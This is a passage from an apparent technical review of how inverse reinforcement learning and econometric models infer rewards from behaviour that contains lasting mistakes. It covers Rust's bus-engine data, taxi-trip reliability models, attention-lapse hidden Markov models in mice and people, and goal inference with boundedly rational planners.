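To fit the model, the economist guesses each type's share of the buses and its rewards, solves for each type's best policy, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each type is for each bus. The economist then re-estimates the shares and rewards using those probabilities as weights, and repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing. This procedure can stop at a solution that isn't the best one. The economist must also account for how a bus's type has already affected its mileage by the first month of data.

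Getting the types wrong can undo much of the benefit. When α varied continuously, Aguirregabiria and Carro's two-type estimator gave −0.36 for a true h of −1 and 1.49 for a true h of 1. Barzegary and Yoganarasimhan ran a related experiment in which they gave the estimator the extra variable but limited it to sorting the values into two groups instead of four. In one design, the estimated maintenance cost was 0.096 with two groups and 0.170 when the variable was ignored.

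Types don't suit a cause that comes and goes, such as a fault that a mechanic eventually fixes. The model instead needs a hidden state with its own rule for changing from month to month. The economist keeps a weight for each state. Each month, the economist spreads the weights according to the chance of moving from one state to another, then multiplies each weight by the probability of Zurcher's actual choice in that state. At the end, the weights add up to the probability of the record. The hidden state makes the planning problem larger, because Zurcher knows that a knocking engine will probably go on knocking. With 100 mileage levels and 10 hidden states, the economist has to calculate the value of the future for 1,000 combinations instead of 100. *Sequential algorithm for structural estimations with equilibrium constraints* (2026) handles a game between firms with a changing state of this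 kind, which the firms observe and the economist does not.

The rule for how the hidden state changes is itself a guess. Chen (2025), in *Robust Structural Estimation under Misspecified Latent-State Dynamics*, asks how far an answer could move if the guess is wrong. The method has four steps:

1. Fit a reference rule, usually one in which each period's hidden value is a fixed fraction of the last one plus new noise.
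2. Allow any other rule that keeps the same long-run spread of hidden values and lies within a chosen Kullback–Leibler divergence of the reference.
3. Under each rule, keep only the rewards for which the model still reproduces the observed choices.
4. Find the lowest and highest values that the quantity of interest can take.

Raising the permitted divergence until the range stops growing shows the worst case. Chen applied the method to new-car purchases in Britain, Germany and France, and the results show that some estimates from a model can be much more reliable than others. For German buyers, the estimated response to prices could be off by at most 15%, but the estimated benefit of a further $3,000 subsidy for electric cars could be off by 103%. For New York taxi drivers on weekdays, a standard measure of how working time responds to pay could be off by 77%.

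### A taste or a mistake

All of these remedies let an unobserved cause persist, but economists usually assume that the cause is a taste or circumstance that really does make one option better for the person. Chen's measure of the benefit to car buyers, for example, counts the hidden part of a car's appeal as a benefit. If some of that appeal rests on a false belief, the bounds do not allow for it.

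In Rust's data, Zurcher replaced the engines of the newer buses about 57,600 miles earlier than those of the 1975 buses, although each replacement cost about 25% more. Rust inferred that the newer buses' running costs must have risen faster. But Zurcher would have made the same replacements if he had wrongly believed that the newer engines wore out sooner. Rust trusted Zurcher because he had more than 20 years' experience and a job to keep. That argument is reasonable for a professional who sees the results of his decisions, but weaker for a household choosing ketchup. A household that avoids the store brand because of one bad bottle years ago would also count as having a lasting taste.

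More data of the same kind may not help, because the model can reproduce any pattern of behaviour P(i | x), where x now includes the hidden state and every option has a positive probability. It does so when the reward u(x, i) equals log P(i | x). The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so V, the log of the sum of exp(Q) over the options, is log 1 = 0 everywhere. Q then equals the reward, and the model predicts exactly the original behaviour. For any lasting mistake, there is therefore a reward function under which the behaviour is not a mistake. This difficulty extends well beyond this model.

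The two readings also give the same forecasts as long as nothing changes, but they imply different decisions. A machine that learned Zurcher's rewards would be right to copy his early replacements if the newer engines really were expensive to keep, but it would waste several thousand dollars on each one if he was mistaken.

Some economists allow for lasting mistakes. Aguirregabiria and colleagues describe a study of McDonald's and Burger King in Britain that estimates each chain's beliefs about its rival separately from the chain's own profits, and allows those beliefs to be wrong. For Zurcher, the most useful addition would be the repair bills and breakdown reports for both groups of buses, which Rust lacked. They would show how fast costs rose, without relying on Zurcher's judgement.

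## Taxi trips and lapses of attention: carelessness that lasts

Rust had only Zurcher's decisions to judge him by, but a city's taxi records come from many drivers. If most of them drive well, an observer can use their trips to identify the drivers who don't. Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014) built an IRL method on this idea in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*. They wanted to learn how strongly drivers prefer to avoid each stretch of road, from records that also include beginners who don't know the roads and cheats who take detours to earn more.

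### One reliability for a whole trip

Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood uses the same β for every action. Zheng and colleagues replaced it with a reliability α, a latent variable between 0 and 1 that can differ from one action to the next:

P(a | s, α, R) ∝ exp(α Q(s, a)).

At α = 1 this is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. Near α = 0 the driver picks almost at random, so the action is about equally likely under every reward function and hardly affects the reward estimate.

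The observer doesn't know any α and needs a prior. Zheng and colleagues expected most actions to be sound and a few to be very bad. They wrote α = exp(−γ²), so that γ = 0 means full reliability, and gave γ a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails:

P(γ) = (k/2) × exp(−k|γ|).

With k = 1.5, the value they used, an action has about a 10% chance of having a reliability below 0.1. With a bell curve of the same height at zero, that chance would be about 0.4%, so the observer would need much stronger evidence before disregarding an action.

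Fitting alternates between two steps, like the economists' procedure for buses with hidden types:

1. Treat the current reward estimate as correct, and estimate each reliability from how the driver's action compares with the alternatives.
2. Hold the reliabilities fixed and re-estimate the reward, giving less weight to unreliable actions.

The first reward estimate comes mostly from drivers who chose well, so it can be used to identify many of the bad actions. Giving those actions less weight improves the next estimate. If most drivers made the same mistake, the first estimate would reward it, and the procedure would then give less weight to the drivers who avoided it.

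With a separate α for each action, errors would still be independent. In their experiments, however, Zheng and colleagues gave all the actions in a trajectory the same α, because they wanted to detect bad trips. The probability of a trip becomes

P(trip | R) = ∫ P(γ) × P(a₁ | s₁, α, R) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, α, R) dγ.

One reliability has to account for the whole trip, just as one hidden type had to account for a bus's whole record.

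To illustrate the difference with just two levels of reliability, suppose that α is 1 for 90% of trips and 0.05 for the other 10%, and that at every junction the better of two turnings is worth three units more. A reliable driver (α = 1) takes the worse turning 4.7% of the time, and a careless one (α = 0.05) takes it 46% of the time. On one trip, the driver comes to ten junctions and takes the worse turning at four of them.

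If each turn has its own α, the observer considers each wrong turn 52% likely to be careless and each right turn 6% likely. If the trip has a single α, the ten probabilities multiply:

- reliable driver: 0.953⁶ × 0.047⁴ ≈ 0.000004
- careless driver: 0.537⁶ × 0.463⁴ ≈ 0.0011

The second figure is about 290 times the first. The prior odds on carelessness were one to nine, so the trip is now 97% likely to be careless. The observer discounts all ten turns, including the correct ones, and gives the driver a 45% chance of getting the next turn wrong, compared with 9% for a driver it knows nothing about.

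Pooling has a drawback when a lapse is brief. If only one turn in ten is wrong, the observer judges the trip more than 99% likely to be reliable and counts the mistake at nearly full weight. With a separate α for each turn, the observer would have discounted that mistake by about half.

### Simulated drivers and Shenzhen taxis

Zheng and colleagues first tested the method on gridworlds, in which each square carries a penalty and the traveller tries to reach an exit with the smallest total penalty. They set the penalties at random and simulated many travellers. In 10% of the trajectories, α averaged 0.1, and in the rest it averaged 0.9. They compared their method with a version that used a bell-curve prior and with Ramachandran and Amir's original, which treats every action as equally reliable.

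The Laplace version did best on all four measures. It had the smallest squared error in the rewards, and its action probabilities ranked the available actions best. It also separated the reliabilities of sound and careless trajectories most clearly and was best at telling one group from the other. The original method did poorly on every measure.

These results show that allowing for bad trajectories helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from modeling carelessness as persistent. None of the three methods fitted a single lower β to all the data or gave each action its own α. The simulated carelessness also matched the method's assumption of one low α for the whole trajectory.

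The test on real taxis used more than 3,000 trips in a part of Shenzhen with about 500 road segments. Zheng and colleagues held back 15% of the trips for testing, all with passengers on board. In the training data, 10% of the trips were anomalous, either because the taxi was empty or because people had labelled the route an apparent detour. The true reward for each road is unknown, so the researchers measured how well each method predicted the test trips. On a typical test trip, the Laplace version gave the driver's actual choices an average probability of about 96%, clearly better than the other two methods. It was also the best at detecting empty taxis in training sets from four different days. It could detect them less well when k was large, because the prior then allows fewer very unreliable trips.

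The drivers of the empty taxis had a different goal, which was to find passengers. They were not careless, and they may have pursued that goal well. Someone who wants to know what drivers with passengers care about can safely discount those trips, but a low α does not measure skill. The model also treats every trip separately, so even if a driver cheats every day, that history does not affect how the model treats the next trip.

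### Attention that comes and goes

A careless spell can also begin and end within one record. Experiments in which a person or animal makes hundreds of quick choices are good for finding such spells, because the experimenter knows the right answers. The classic model of these experiments assumes that the subject has the same chance of a lapse in attention on every trial, regardless of what happened on earlier trials.

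Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, compared that model with one in which attention has a hidden state zₜ that can last. The chance of each state depends on the previous one:

P(zₜ = j | zₜ₋₁ = i) = Aᵢⱼ.

Each state has its own rule for how the subject chooses. Lapses are independent only if the rows of A are identical, so that a lapse is equally likely whether or not the subject is lapsing now.

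Suppose a person makes errors on 5% of choices when attentive and 50% when inattentive. From one choice to the next, the person stays attentive with probability 0.98 if already attentive, and stays inattentive with probability 0.92 if already inattentive. In the long run, this person is inattentive 20% of the time and makes errors on 14% of choices.

After one error, the probability that the person was inattentive is (0.2 × 0.5) / 0.14 ≈ 0.71. The probability of inattention on the next choice is 0.71 × 0.92 + 0.29 × 0.02 ≈ 0.66, so the probability of another error is 0.66 × 0.5 + 0.34 × 0.05 ≈ 0.35. After a correct choice, the probability of an error is 0.11. Repeating the calculation for a third error gives a probability of 0.14 × 0.35 × 0.44 ≈ 0.022 for three errors in a row. If lapses were independent, it would be 0.14³ ≈ 0.0027, about an eighth as large. The overall error rate is 14%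 in both cases, so an observer has to look at the order of the errors to tell the two cases apart.

In the main experiment, 37 mice turned a wheel to show whether a striped pattern had appeared on the left or the right. A model with three states predicted new choices better than the independent-lapse model for every mouse. In the attentive state the mouse relied mainly on the pattern, and in each of the two biased states it favoured one side. The median mouse stayed in the attentive state for 24 trials at a time and in the biased states for 13 and 12. If lapses were independent and made up 20% of trials, a run of lapses would last 1.25 trials on average.

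For one typical mouse, the three-state model assigned 900 held-out choices a probability about 10²⁴ times as high as the independent-lapse model did. The ratio is this large because a small average advantage per trial multiplies over 900 trials. Across all the mice, the three-state model's predictions were only 2.8% more accurate. Response times, which Ashwood and colleagues did not use to fit the states, give separate support for the model. They were distributed differently in the attentive and biased states in all 37 mice, and the slowest responses came in the biased states.

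In a second experiment, mice usually began a session in a biased state and seldom became attentive within the first 50 trials, so an observer who kept only the start of each session would have seen their worst performance.

Ashwood and colleagues found lasting states in people too, but of a different kind. Their 27 participants judged which of two patterns of moving dots moved more coherently. For 24 of them, a model with two or three hidden states predicted choices better than a model with independent lapses. In the two-state model, participants were fairly attentive in both states but favoured a different answer in each. This is evidence of a bias that lasts for many trials, rather than of inattention.

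Glukhova, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Sharing the spotlight*, looked for attentional states in 11 people, two monkeys and three mice that chased leaf-shaped targets in virtual reality. All three species stayed in a state for several trials, and sometimes for tens of trials. But the researchers had first smoothed the data over windows of five trials, which makes neighbouring trials look alike even if attention does not last, so the short runs are weak evidence of lasting states.

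### Less interested, or less attentive

*HMM for Discovering Decision-Making Dynamics Using Reinforcement Learning Experiments* (Guo, Zeng and Wang, 2024) gives better evidence that people's lapses of attention cluster in time. Its participants, 168 people with depression and 40 healthy controls, had to say whether a cartoon face had a short or a long mouth. The mouths differed only slightly in length, and correct answers about one face earned rewards more often than correct answers about the other. In the model, an engaged participant follows the Boltzmann rule, using the rewards learned so far, and a lapsing participant presses either button with equal probability.

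For participants with depression, the estimated chance of lapsing on the next trial was 0.8% after an engaged trial and 97.2% after a lapse. For the controls it was 0.3% and 98.7%. If lapses were independent, the two figures within each group would be equal. At these rates a run of lapses would last 36 trials on average for participants with depression and 77 for controls. The analysis covered a block of only 100 trials, so many runs would have continued to the end of it.

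Earlier studies, whose models had no lapses, found that people with depression had a lower reward sensitivity, the number that multiplies expected reward in the choice rule and so plays the part of β. Guo and colleagues, whose model included lapses, found almost the same sensitivity in both groups, 3.34 with depression and 3.29 without. On this account, the participants with depression responded to rewards as much as the others did but lost concentration sooner, spending less time engaged, especially in the last quarter of the block.

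Clinicians' ratings support the second account. Participants whom clinicians rated as having more trouble concentrating had lower engagement scores, and the association was statistically significant in the first three quarters of the block.

Guo and colleagues simulated participants who switched between engagement and lapses, with a true sensitivity of 4. The model without lapses estimated the sensitivity at between 2.0 and 2.3, and adding participants or trials did not bring the estimate closer to 4. The model with lapses was off by 0.1 or less. It weights each choice by the probability that the participant was engaged, much as Zheng and colleagues weight actions by their reliability.

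Choices alone do not always reveal a lapse, since a random guess between two buttons is right half the time. Bian, Guo and Wang (2025) modeled response times along with choices in *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments*. In their simulations, a model that used only choices identified the hidden state correctly on about 80% of trials, and the model that also used response times did better. Precise timestamps in a demonstration could help an observer in the same way.

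Lapses can also produce systematic errors rather than random guesses. *Shared Hidden-factor Information Framework for Multiple Behavioral Tasks* (Bian, Wang and Guo, 2026) studies a second task, in which participants report the direction of an arrow surrounded by distracting arrows. In its model, a participant who loses focus still responds automatically to the distractors, so the errors tend to follow the surrounding arrows.

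The timing of lapses may also depend on what has just happened. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* (2025), an analysis of 123 mice, found that a model predicted choices better when the chance of changing internal state could depend on recent choices, stimuli and rewards. If the same is true of people, an observer who discards every lapse could lose information about the reward, because a person might stop paying attention when the task offers little that they want.

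### Estimating β instead of assuming it

Many IRL methods have no hidden attention state and fix β in advance, often at 1. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of estimating β first. In gridworlds, they had simulated people pursue four known reward functions, collected five pieces of feedback on each, and chose the β that best explained the feedback. They then used that β to infer an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback. They measured regret, the true reward lost by acting on the inferred reward.

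When the simulated person followed the Boltzmann rule, the estimated β did about as well as the true one. A fixed β of 1 did much worse when the person was very noisy. Assuming too low a β did much less damage than assuming too high a one.

When β is high, a single mistake can practically rule out the true reward. If the person picks an option worth g less than the best one, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most exp(−βg). For g = 2, this limit is 0.14 at β = 1 and 0.00005 at β = 5.

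Ghosal and colleagues also argue that if the person never makes mistakes, the true reward is a best-fitting reward at any β. Their proof leaves out the sum over the other options. With it included, a reward that exaggerates the gaps between options can fit flawless choices better than the true one does. A weaker version of their point still holds for choices between two options. There, a reward with the right ranking always fits flawless choices better than one with the ranking reversed, and a low β only makes the difference in fit smaller.

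Bajgar and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they tested their method with four levels of β. Slightly underestimating the expert's rationality appeared to work better than overestimating it.

A low β can also compensate for repetition. One trip at β = 2 multiplies the odds that the commuter prefers route A by e², and so do four trips at β = 0.5. An observer who knew that she made only one choice in four days could therefore get the right answer by dividing β by four. But an observer who estimates β from the same trips will raise it, because a very high β fits those trips best.

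Ghosal and colleagues then simulated people with systematic biases. Estimating β reduced regret for people who gave too little weight to the future and for people who paid too much attention to the most intense moment of an experience. It did not help for people who were consistently too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen next. Under the strongest versions of that bias, no reward function with Boltzmann noise reproduced the behaviour well. Even for the first two biases, an observer who knew the exact bias often did much better than one who estimated β.

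Seven real people also gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls. Estimating β improved the rewards inferred from these demonstrations. It made little difference when the same people compared pairs of trajectories, which they did almost perfectly. Seven people are too few to show how large the benefit would usually be.

One β per person still can't represent someone who is careful about some things and careless about others. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that gives each feature of a task its own rationality coefficient. A person might watch a cup's distance from the table during a first batch of demonstrations but never think about its angle. The robot then asks the person for new demonstrations that pay attention to the neglected feature, and gives that feature a high coefficient in the second batch only. The reward stays the same across both batches.

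Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposed letting β vary with the state, so that a driver could be dependable on open roads and erratic at a complicated roundabout. The probability of a trajectory is then

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(−Σ β(s) × cost(s)),

where the sum runs over the states visited. Only the product of β and cost appears in the formula. A roundabout with a cost of 2 and a β of 0.5 has exactly the same effect as one with a cost of 1 and a β of 1, so one driver's record can't separate them. Lerner's solution is to observe several people who share a reward but differ in where they are erratic.

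There is little evidence for this proposal. Lerner recovered the parameters from data that the model itself generated in a small gridworld, but did not run the planned experiments with human data. Even if the proposal works, a fixed β(s) makes a driver's choice at the roundabout unpredictable every time, without making her repeat the same wrong exit.

### A careless driver who is consistent

Lowering β or α works well when a person's errors point in different directions, because no reward function explains such errors well. But if a driver makes the same wrong choice every time, another reward function explains her choices almost perfectly, so it is harder to recognise that she is mistaken.

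The earlier example with two levels of reliability shows how far a trip-level α can help. Suppose the driver turns right at ten similar junctions, although turning left is worth three units more to her. The observer compares her true reward with a wrong one, under which turning right is worth three units more. If α is fixed at 1, each turn multiplies the odds in favor of the wrong reward by e³ ≈ 20, and all ten together multiply them by about 10¹³.

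With an unknown α for the trip, the true reward remains possible if she is careless:

- true reward, careless driver: 0.1 × 0.463¹⁰ ≈ 0.00004
- wrong reward, reliable driver: 0.9 × 0.953¹⁰ ≈ 0.55

The evidence for the wrong reward falls from 10¹³ to about 12,000. It is still overwhelming, and it roughly doubles with each further right turn, because a driver who chooses almost at random turns right only about half the time. The observer becomes nearly certain that the driver is reliable and wants to turn right.

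A hidden attention state has the same weakness if inattention means random choice. Adding a state biased towards the right, like those Ashwood and colleagues found in mice, would explain the run of right turns. But the researchers knew which answers were correct, whereas this driver's observer doesn't know which turn is better for her.

Other drivers can supply the missing information if they share her reward but not her habit. In the Shenzhen data, a detour that only a few drivers take stands out. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) uses differences between demonstrators more directly. A model with β alone assumes that everyone knows the true reward without bias. The paper's model gives each demonstrator a separate error in the reward they pursue, so it can represent someone who consistently pursues the wrong reward.

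Some lasting errors of attention can't be mistaken for preferences. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) includes a test with 100 simulated drives by a driver whose limited attention was biased towards some kinds of object. Even the best-fitting combination of rewards, β, random choices and weight on the future did not capture the driver's behaviour. The observer can at least tell from the poor fit that something is wrong with the model, which isn't possible with the driver who always turns right.

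## Locked doors and keys: one bad plan behind many wrong moves

A bad plan can lead to many different wrong moves. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues studied such plans in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), using a puzzle called Doors, Keys and Gems. A simulated agent walks through a maze to collect one of three coloured gems, and an observer has to infer which one is its goal. Some gems are behind locked doors. Each key opens only one door, so an agent that uses its keys badly may never reach its gem.

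In one example, the agent wants the blue gem, which is behind more than one door. It has one key and needs two more from the bottom of the maze, but it ignores them, uses its key on the first door and gets stuck. Every step towards that door is wrong compared with the best route to the gem, but all of these steps come from the agent's one failure to plan far enough ahead to see that it will need more keys. In another example, the agent makes a similar mistake but can still recover, so it turns back for a key it had passed.

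### Six steps the wrong way

A simplified version of the second example, with illustrative numbers, shows what an observer using an independent-error model infers when the agent turns back. A corridor has a yellow gem at its right end. A blue gem is also to the right, behind a locked door whose key is at the left end. The agent starts in the middle, walks six steps right, then turns round and walks back. The observer initially considers the two gems equally likely to be the agent's goal.

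Suppose each step costs one unit of reward and β is 0.5. A step in the wrong direction leaves the agent two steps further from its goal than a step in the right direction, so the Boltzmann rule makes the right step e ≈ 2.7 times as likely. An agent that wants the blue gem should fetch the key first, so under the model each of the six steps to the right counts as a separate mistake, and together they multiply the odds on yellow by e⁶ ≈ 403. Each step back divides the odds by e, so they are even again only when the agent is back where it started. A higher β makes each step change the odds more, whether the agent is moving away or coming back, so the odds still take six steps to recover.

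A second observer allows for plans. This observer assumes that an agent that wants the blue gem overlooks the key 30% of the time, follows its plan for six steps and then plans again. An agent that wants the yellow gem has no good reason to turn back, and does so after six steps only 1% of the time. The probability that each observer gives to yellow is then:

| What the agent has done | Independent errors | One plan, then a new one |
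|---|---|---|
| Six steps right | 99.8% | 77% |
| One step back | 99.3% | 3% |
| Three steps back | 95% | 3% |
| Six steps back | 50% | 3% |

The second observer is less sure of yellow after six steps because a single oversight would explain all six. The first step back is very informative because it shows that the agent has changed its plan. The later steps back add no information, since they only carry out the new plan.

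### A planner that stops early

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model of the agent replaces random actions with random planning. It works as follows:

1. The agent has one goal, which it keeps throughout.
2. It draws a search budget, the number of future states it will examine before it stops thinking.
3. It searches for a route, favouring states for which the steps taken so far plus the estimated distance still to go are smallest. When the budget runs out, the route to the last state it chose becomes its plan, even if that state is short of the goal.
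4. It carries out the plan exactly.
5. When the plan ends, or something unexpected happens, it draws a new budget and plans again from where it is.

With the usual settings, the agent has a 5% chance of losing patience after each state it examines, and it stops the second time this happens. On average it examines 38 states, but about 12% of searches end after ten or fewer.

The estimated distance is often the number of squares across and up to the gem, ignoring walls and doors. A state just beyond the first door therefore looks promising, even if the agent has spent its last key to get there. A longer search would reveal the problem. The search is also random, but only slightly, since the agent is about 1/22,000 as likely to choose a state next if its estimated route is one step longer. Most of the agent's mistakes therefore come from stopping early and from a misleading estimate of distance.

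For a run of moves that belongs to a single plan, the likelihood is

P(moves | goal) = Σ P(plan | goal) × P(moves | plan),

where the sum runs over possible plans. The last factor is 1 if the moves follow the plan and 0 if they don't, so a long run of wrong moves is no less probable than the plan behind it.

### Following many possible plans

The observer can't list every plan, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues developed Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), which keeps a limited number of guesses called particles. Each particle is a simulated agent with a goal and a plan. In the main accuracy tests there were ten particles for each possible goal. At every time step, SIPS does the following:

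1. It moves each simulated agent one step along its plan. It runs a new search only for an agent whose plan has run out.
2. It multiplies each particle's weight by how well the simulated agent's state matches the real one. The comparison allows for a little error in the observations, so an agent one square away keeps about 0.03% of the weight that an exact match would have.
3. If a few particles hold nearly all the weight, it copies the heavy ones and drops most of the light ones.

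The probability of a goal is the share of total weight held by particles with that goal. A particle in which the agent wants the blue gem but has overlooked a key can match the real agent's actions for many steps without losing any weight.

If the real agent does something that none of the simulated agents planned, SIPS needs new guesses. An optional step called rejuvenation gives a simulated agent a different goal or makes it replan from around the point where it diverged from the real agent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found this step necessary for handling very poor plans but hard to tune.

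### Matching people's guesses

In a pilot study, people watched ten recorded runs of the gem puzzle, six of which contained a clear mistake or a failure. Every six steps, they judged which gem the agent wanted. The paper reports eight participants in the main text but five in the supplement. Over all the runs, SIPS's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with the average human judgement, compared with 0.51 for a baseline that used the Boltzmann likelihood of Bayesian IRL.

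In the run where the agent turned back for a second key, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.80. People and SIPS switched from the yellow gem to the blue one when the agent turned round, while the baseline kept giving yellow a high probability. In the run where the agent used up its key, the baseline favoured the red gem both before and after. No gem was reachable any more, so every action was equally good under every goal and the probabilities stopped changing.

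These correlations probably overstate the harm done by assuming independent errors, because the baseline also assumed an extremely noisy agent. This agent earned a reward only for reaching its gem, and each step cut that reward by 10%. For a gem 20 steps away, a step in the right direction was therefore worth only slightly more than a step in the wrong one. At the β of 5 that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used for this comparison, the right step was only about an eighth more likely. A baseline with a fixed penalty per step would have learned more from each move.

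### Finding the true goal

The accuracy tests covered four puzzles: the gem maze, a taxi that must deliver a passenger, lettered blocks that an agent stacks to spell a word, and a simulated attack on computer servers.

The Bayesian IRL baseline needs the value of every action in every state. It computes these by value iteration, which updates the values repeatedly until they settle. The gem maze has about 100,000 states and the server puzzle about 10³⁰, and the values often hadn't settled even after a million updates. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore added an "oracle" version that concentrated its updates on states from the test runs. This version is impractical because it requires knowing in advance where the agent will go, but it better shows how the likelihood performs when computing power is not the obstacle.

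The supplement adds an older method known as plan recognition as planning. It finds the shortest complete route that begins with the moves seen so far, and makes a goal exponentially less probable for every step by which that route exceeds the best one. For runs by imperfect planners, each method ranked the true goal first this often after three quarters of the run:

| Puzzle | Possible goals | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Oracle Bayesian IRL | Plan recognition |
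|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 79% | 100% |
| Gem maze | 3 | 70% | 33% | 75% | 83% |
| Lettered blocks | 5 | 97% | 53% | 93% | 100% |
| Server attack | 20 | 80% | 5% | 100% | 100% |

Ordinary Bayesian IRL did no better than guessing in the gem maze and the server puzzle. The oracle version beat SIPS in three of the four puzzles, and plan recognition did best in all four. SIPS did worse than plan recognition even though the agents in these runs followed SIPS's own planning model with the same settings, so the results give little reason to think that modelling plans makes the top guess more accurate. However, plan recognition does badly when failure is permanent, which most of the puzzles did not allow. After the agent wasted its key, plan recognition divided its probability equally among the three gems.

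SIPS did better on the probability it gave the true goal. Halfway through these runs, that probability was higher than the oracle's in all four puzzles and higher than plan recognition's in three. SIPS was also fast enough to use while the agent was still moving. In the gem maze it averaged 0.9 seconds per step, compared with 3.1 for plan recognition and 133 for ordinary Bayesian IRL. The gap between SIPS and Bayesian IRL is too large to be explained by the different programming languages and computers used for them.

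The researchers also had five people solve 15 gem mazes and 15 block puzzles each, with assigned goals. Three quarters of the way through each run, SIPS ranked the assigned goal first in 79% of the mazes and 73% of the block puzzles. These results are similar to those with simulated planners, which is encouraging because nobody knows exactly how people plan. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave no baseline results for the human runs, so we can't tell whether a Boltzmann model would have done worse.

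### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) added two other kinds of mistake to this planner. An agent may occasionally carry out an action it did not plan, such as dropping a block in the wrong place, and these slips are independent of one another. An agent may also confuse its goal with a similar one for a while, and stack P-A-E-R when it wants to spell "pear".

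At each step, an agent with the right word in mind has a fixed chance of scrambling it, and a confused agent has the same chance of recovering. A chance of 0.2 fitted the human judgements best, which makes a confusion last five steps on average. At that rate, an agent that starts with the right word has a 46% chance of being confused five steps later. That seems far too high for adults spelling short words, so 0.2 is better read as a setting that helps the model fit than as an estimate of how often people get confused.

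Alanqary and colleagues showed people 16 runs in each of two puzzles and asked them to guess the goal as each run went on. They analysed answers from 18 people for the gem maze and 27 for the blocks. The full model's correlations with the average judgements were 0.87 and 0.86, higher overall than those for a Boltzmann model or for versions with one kind of mistake removed. When an agent had stacked "paer", people recognised that the goal was "pear". The Boltzmann model gave more probability to "reap", which was fewer moves away.

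The full model's advantage depended on the kind of mistake. In the gem maze, the Boltzmann model matched people slightly better than the full model when the agent had taken only a few accidental steps. It also did well on planning mistakes in the block puzzle. Alanqary and colleagues suggest that this is because the agent needed to undo only one or two moves, which random slips can easily explain. Treating errors as independent is a reasonable approximation when the effects of a bad plan are that brief.

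This Boltzmann baseline was fairer than the earlier one, because it included a fixed penalty per step and the researchers fitted its β. But in the gem maze, the best β was 0.125, the lowest value they tried, so a lower one might have narrowed the gap with the full model. They also chose each model's settings using the judgements they scored it on, although the full model kept its lead across most other settings.

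An inferred goal can match human observers' judgments and still be wrong, because observers can be wrong too. But people did seem to use more information than they could report. They noticed that there was a mistake in 81% of the flawed gem-maze runs they were asked about and 70% of the flawed block runs, yet they correctly identified accidental actions only 20% of the time.

### From goals to rewards

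All these tests measure only which item on a short list an agent wants, while reward inference also estimates how much it wants each one. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) estimates both with an algorithm derived from SIPS, which can infer goals, rewards, costs and beliefs together. In its model, the agent chooses a goal once, at the start, by applying the Boltzmann rule to each goal's reward minus the cost of the shortest path there. A walk to the blue gem therefore counts as one choice of that gem, however many steps it takes.

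Other recent work differs in where it models errors. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), a method for teaching robots from a few demonstrations, allows for imperfect choices both in the plan for a task and in the movements that carry it out. Its hypotheses are short programs that describe subgoals, their order and any physical constraints. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) builds on earlier inverse-planning research but returns to modeling a separate Boltzmann choice at each step, given the agent's goal and current beliefs.

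### How far ahead someone looks

Someone who plans badly today may well plan badly tomorrow, even if the plan itself is different. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) tried to infer this more lasting limit along with the reward. In their opening example, an agent prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to find, but heads for the blue star when finding the orange one takes a harder search. A model with limited search can explain this change, but a Boltzmann model can't, because the best route to the orange star is no longer than before.

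Their likelihood for one agent's record is

P(record | R) = Π Σ P(β | agent) × P(a | s, R, β),

where the product runs over the moves. Here β is the length of a search, not the rationality coefficient. Because the sum is inside the product, the agent draws a new budget for every move, and only the distribution of budgets lasts. Zheng and colleagues, who gave each taxi trip a single reliability, put the sum outside. Once the observer knows an agent's distribution, one short search doesn't make another more likely. The model can still produce repeated mistakes, like those of Ramachandran and Amir's short-sighted planner.

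The calculation takes little computation for any search that can stop at any time and return its best answer so far. Running such a search for 20 steps also produces the results of every shorter search, so the observer doesn't need to run those separately.

Jacob and colleagues tested the model in three settings:

- In simulated mazes with five exits, agents had budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps. The model predicted 44% of their next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model, and recovered the budgets almost perfectly. The agents had followed the model's own rules. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors came from wrongly inferred rewards, so the test is better evidence about budgets than about preferences.
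- In a game with about 47,000 rounds, one person described a colour so that a partner could pick it out from three. The budget was the number of times the speaker reasoned about how the listener would understand the words. With separate budgets for six levels of skill, the model identified the colour 84.0% of the time, against 83.9% for a Boltzmann model. With separate budgets for easy, medium and hard rounds, it did worse, at 82.7% against 83.5%.
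- In human chess games, the model predicted 44.2% of moves when it had separate budgets for players of different strength. The rival here was a stronger one than a Boltzmann model: it also searched ahead, but varied how far players trusted their first instincts. It predicted 43.8%.

The gains for human behaviour are therefore very small. The inferred budgets do make sense, since stronger chess players and players with more time had larger ones. But Jacob and colleagues fitted the budgets to groups of people rather than individuals, and in chess they assumed that players wanted to win. None of the human tests shows that inferring a budget makes the inferred reward more accurate.

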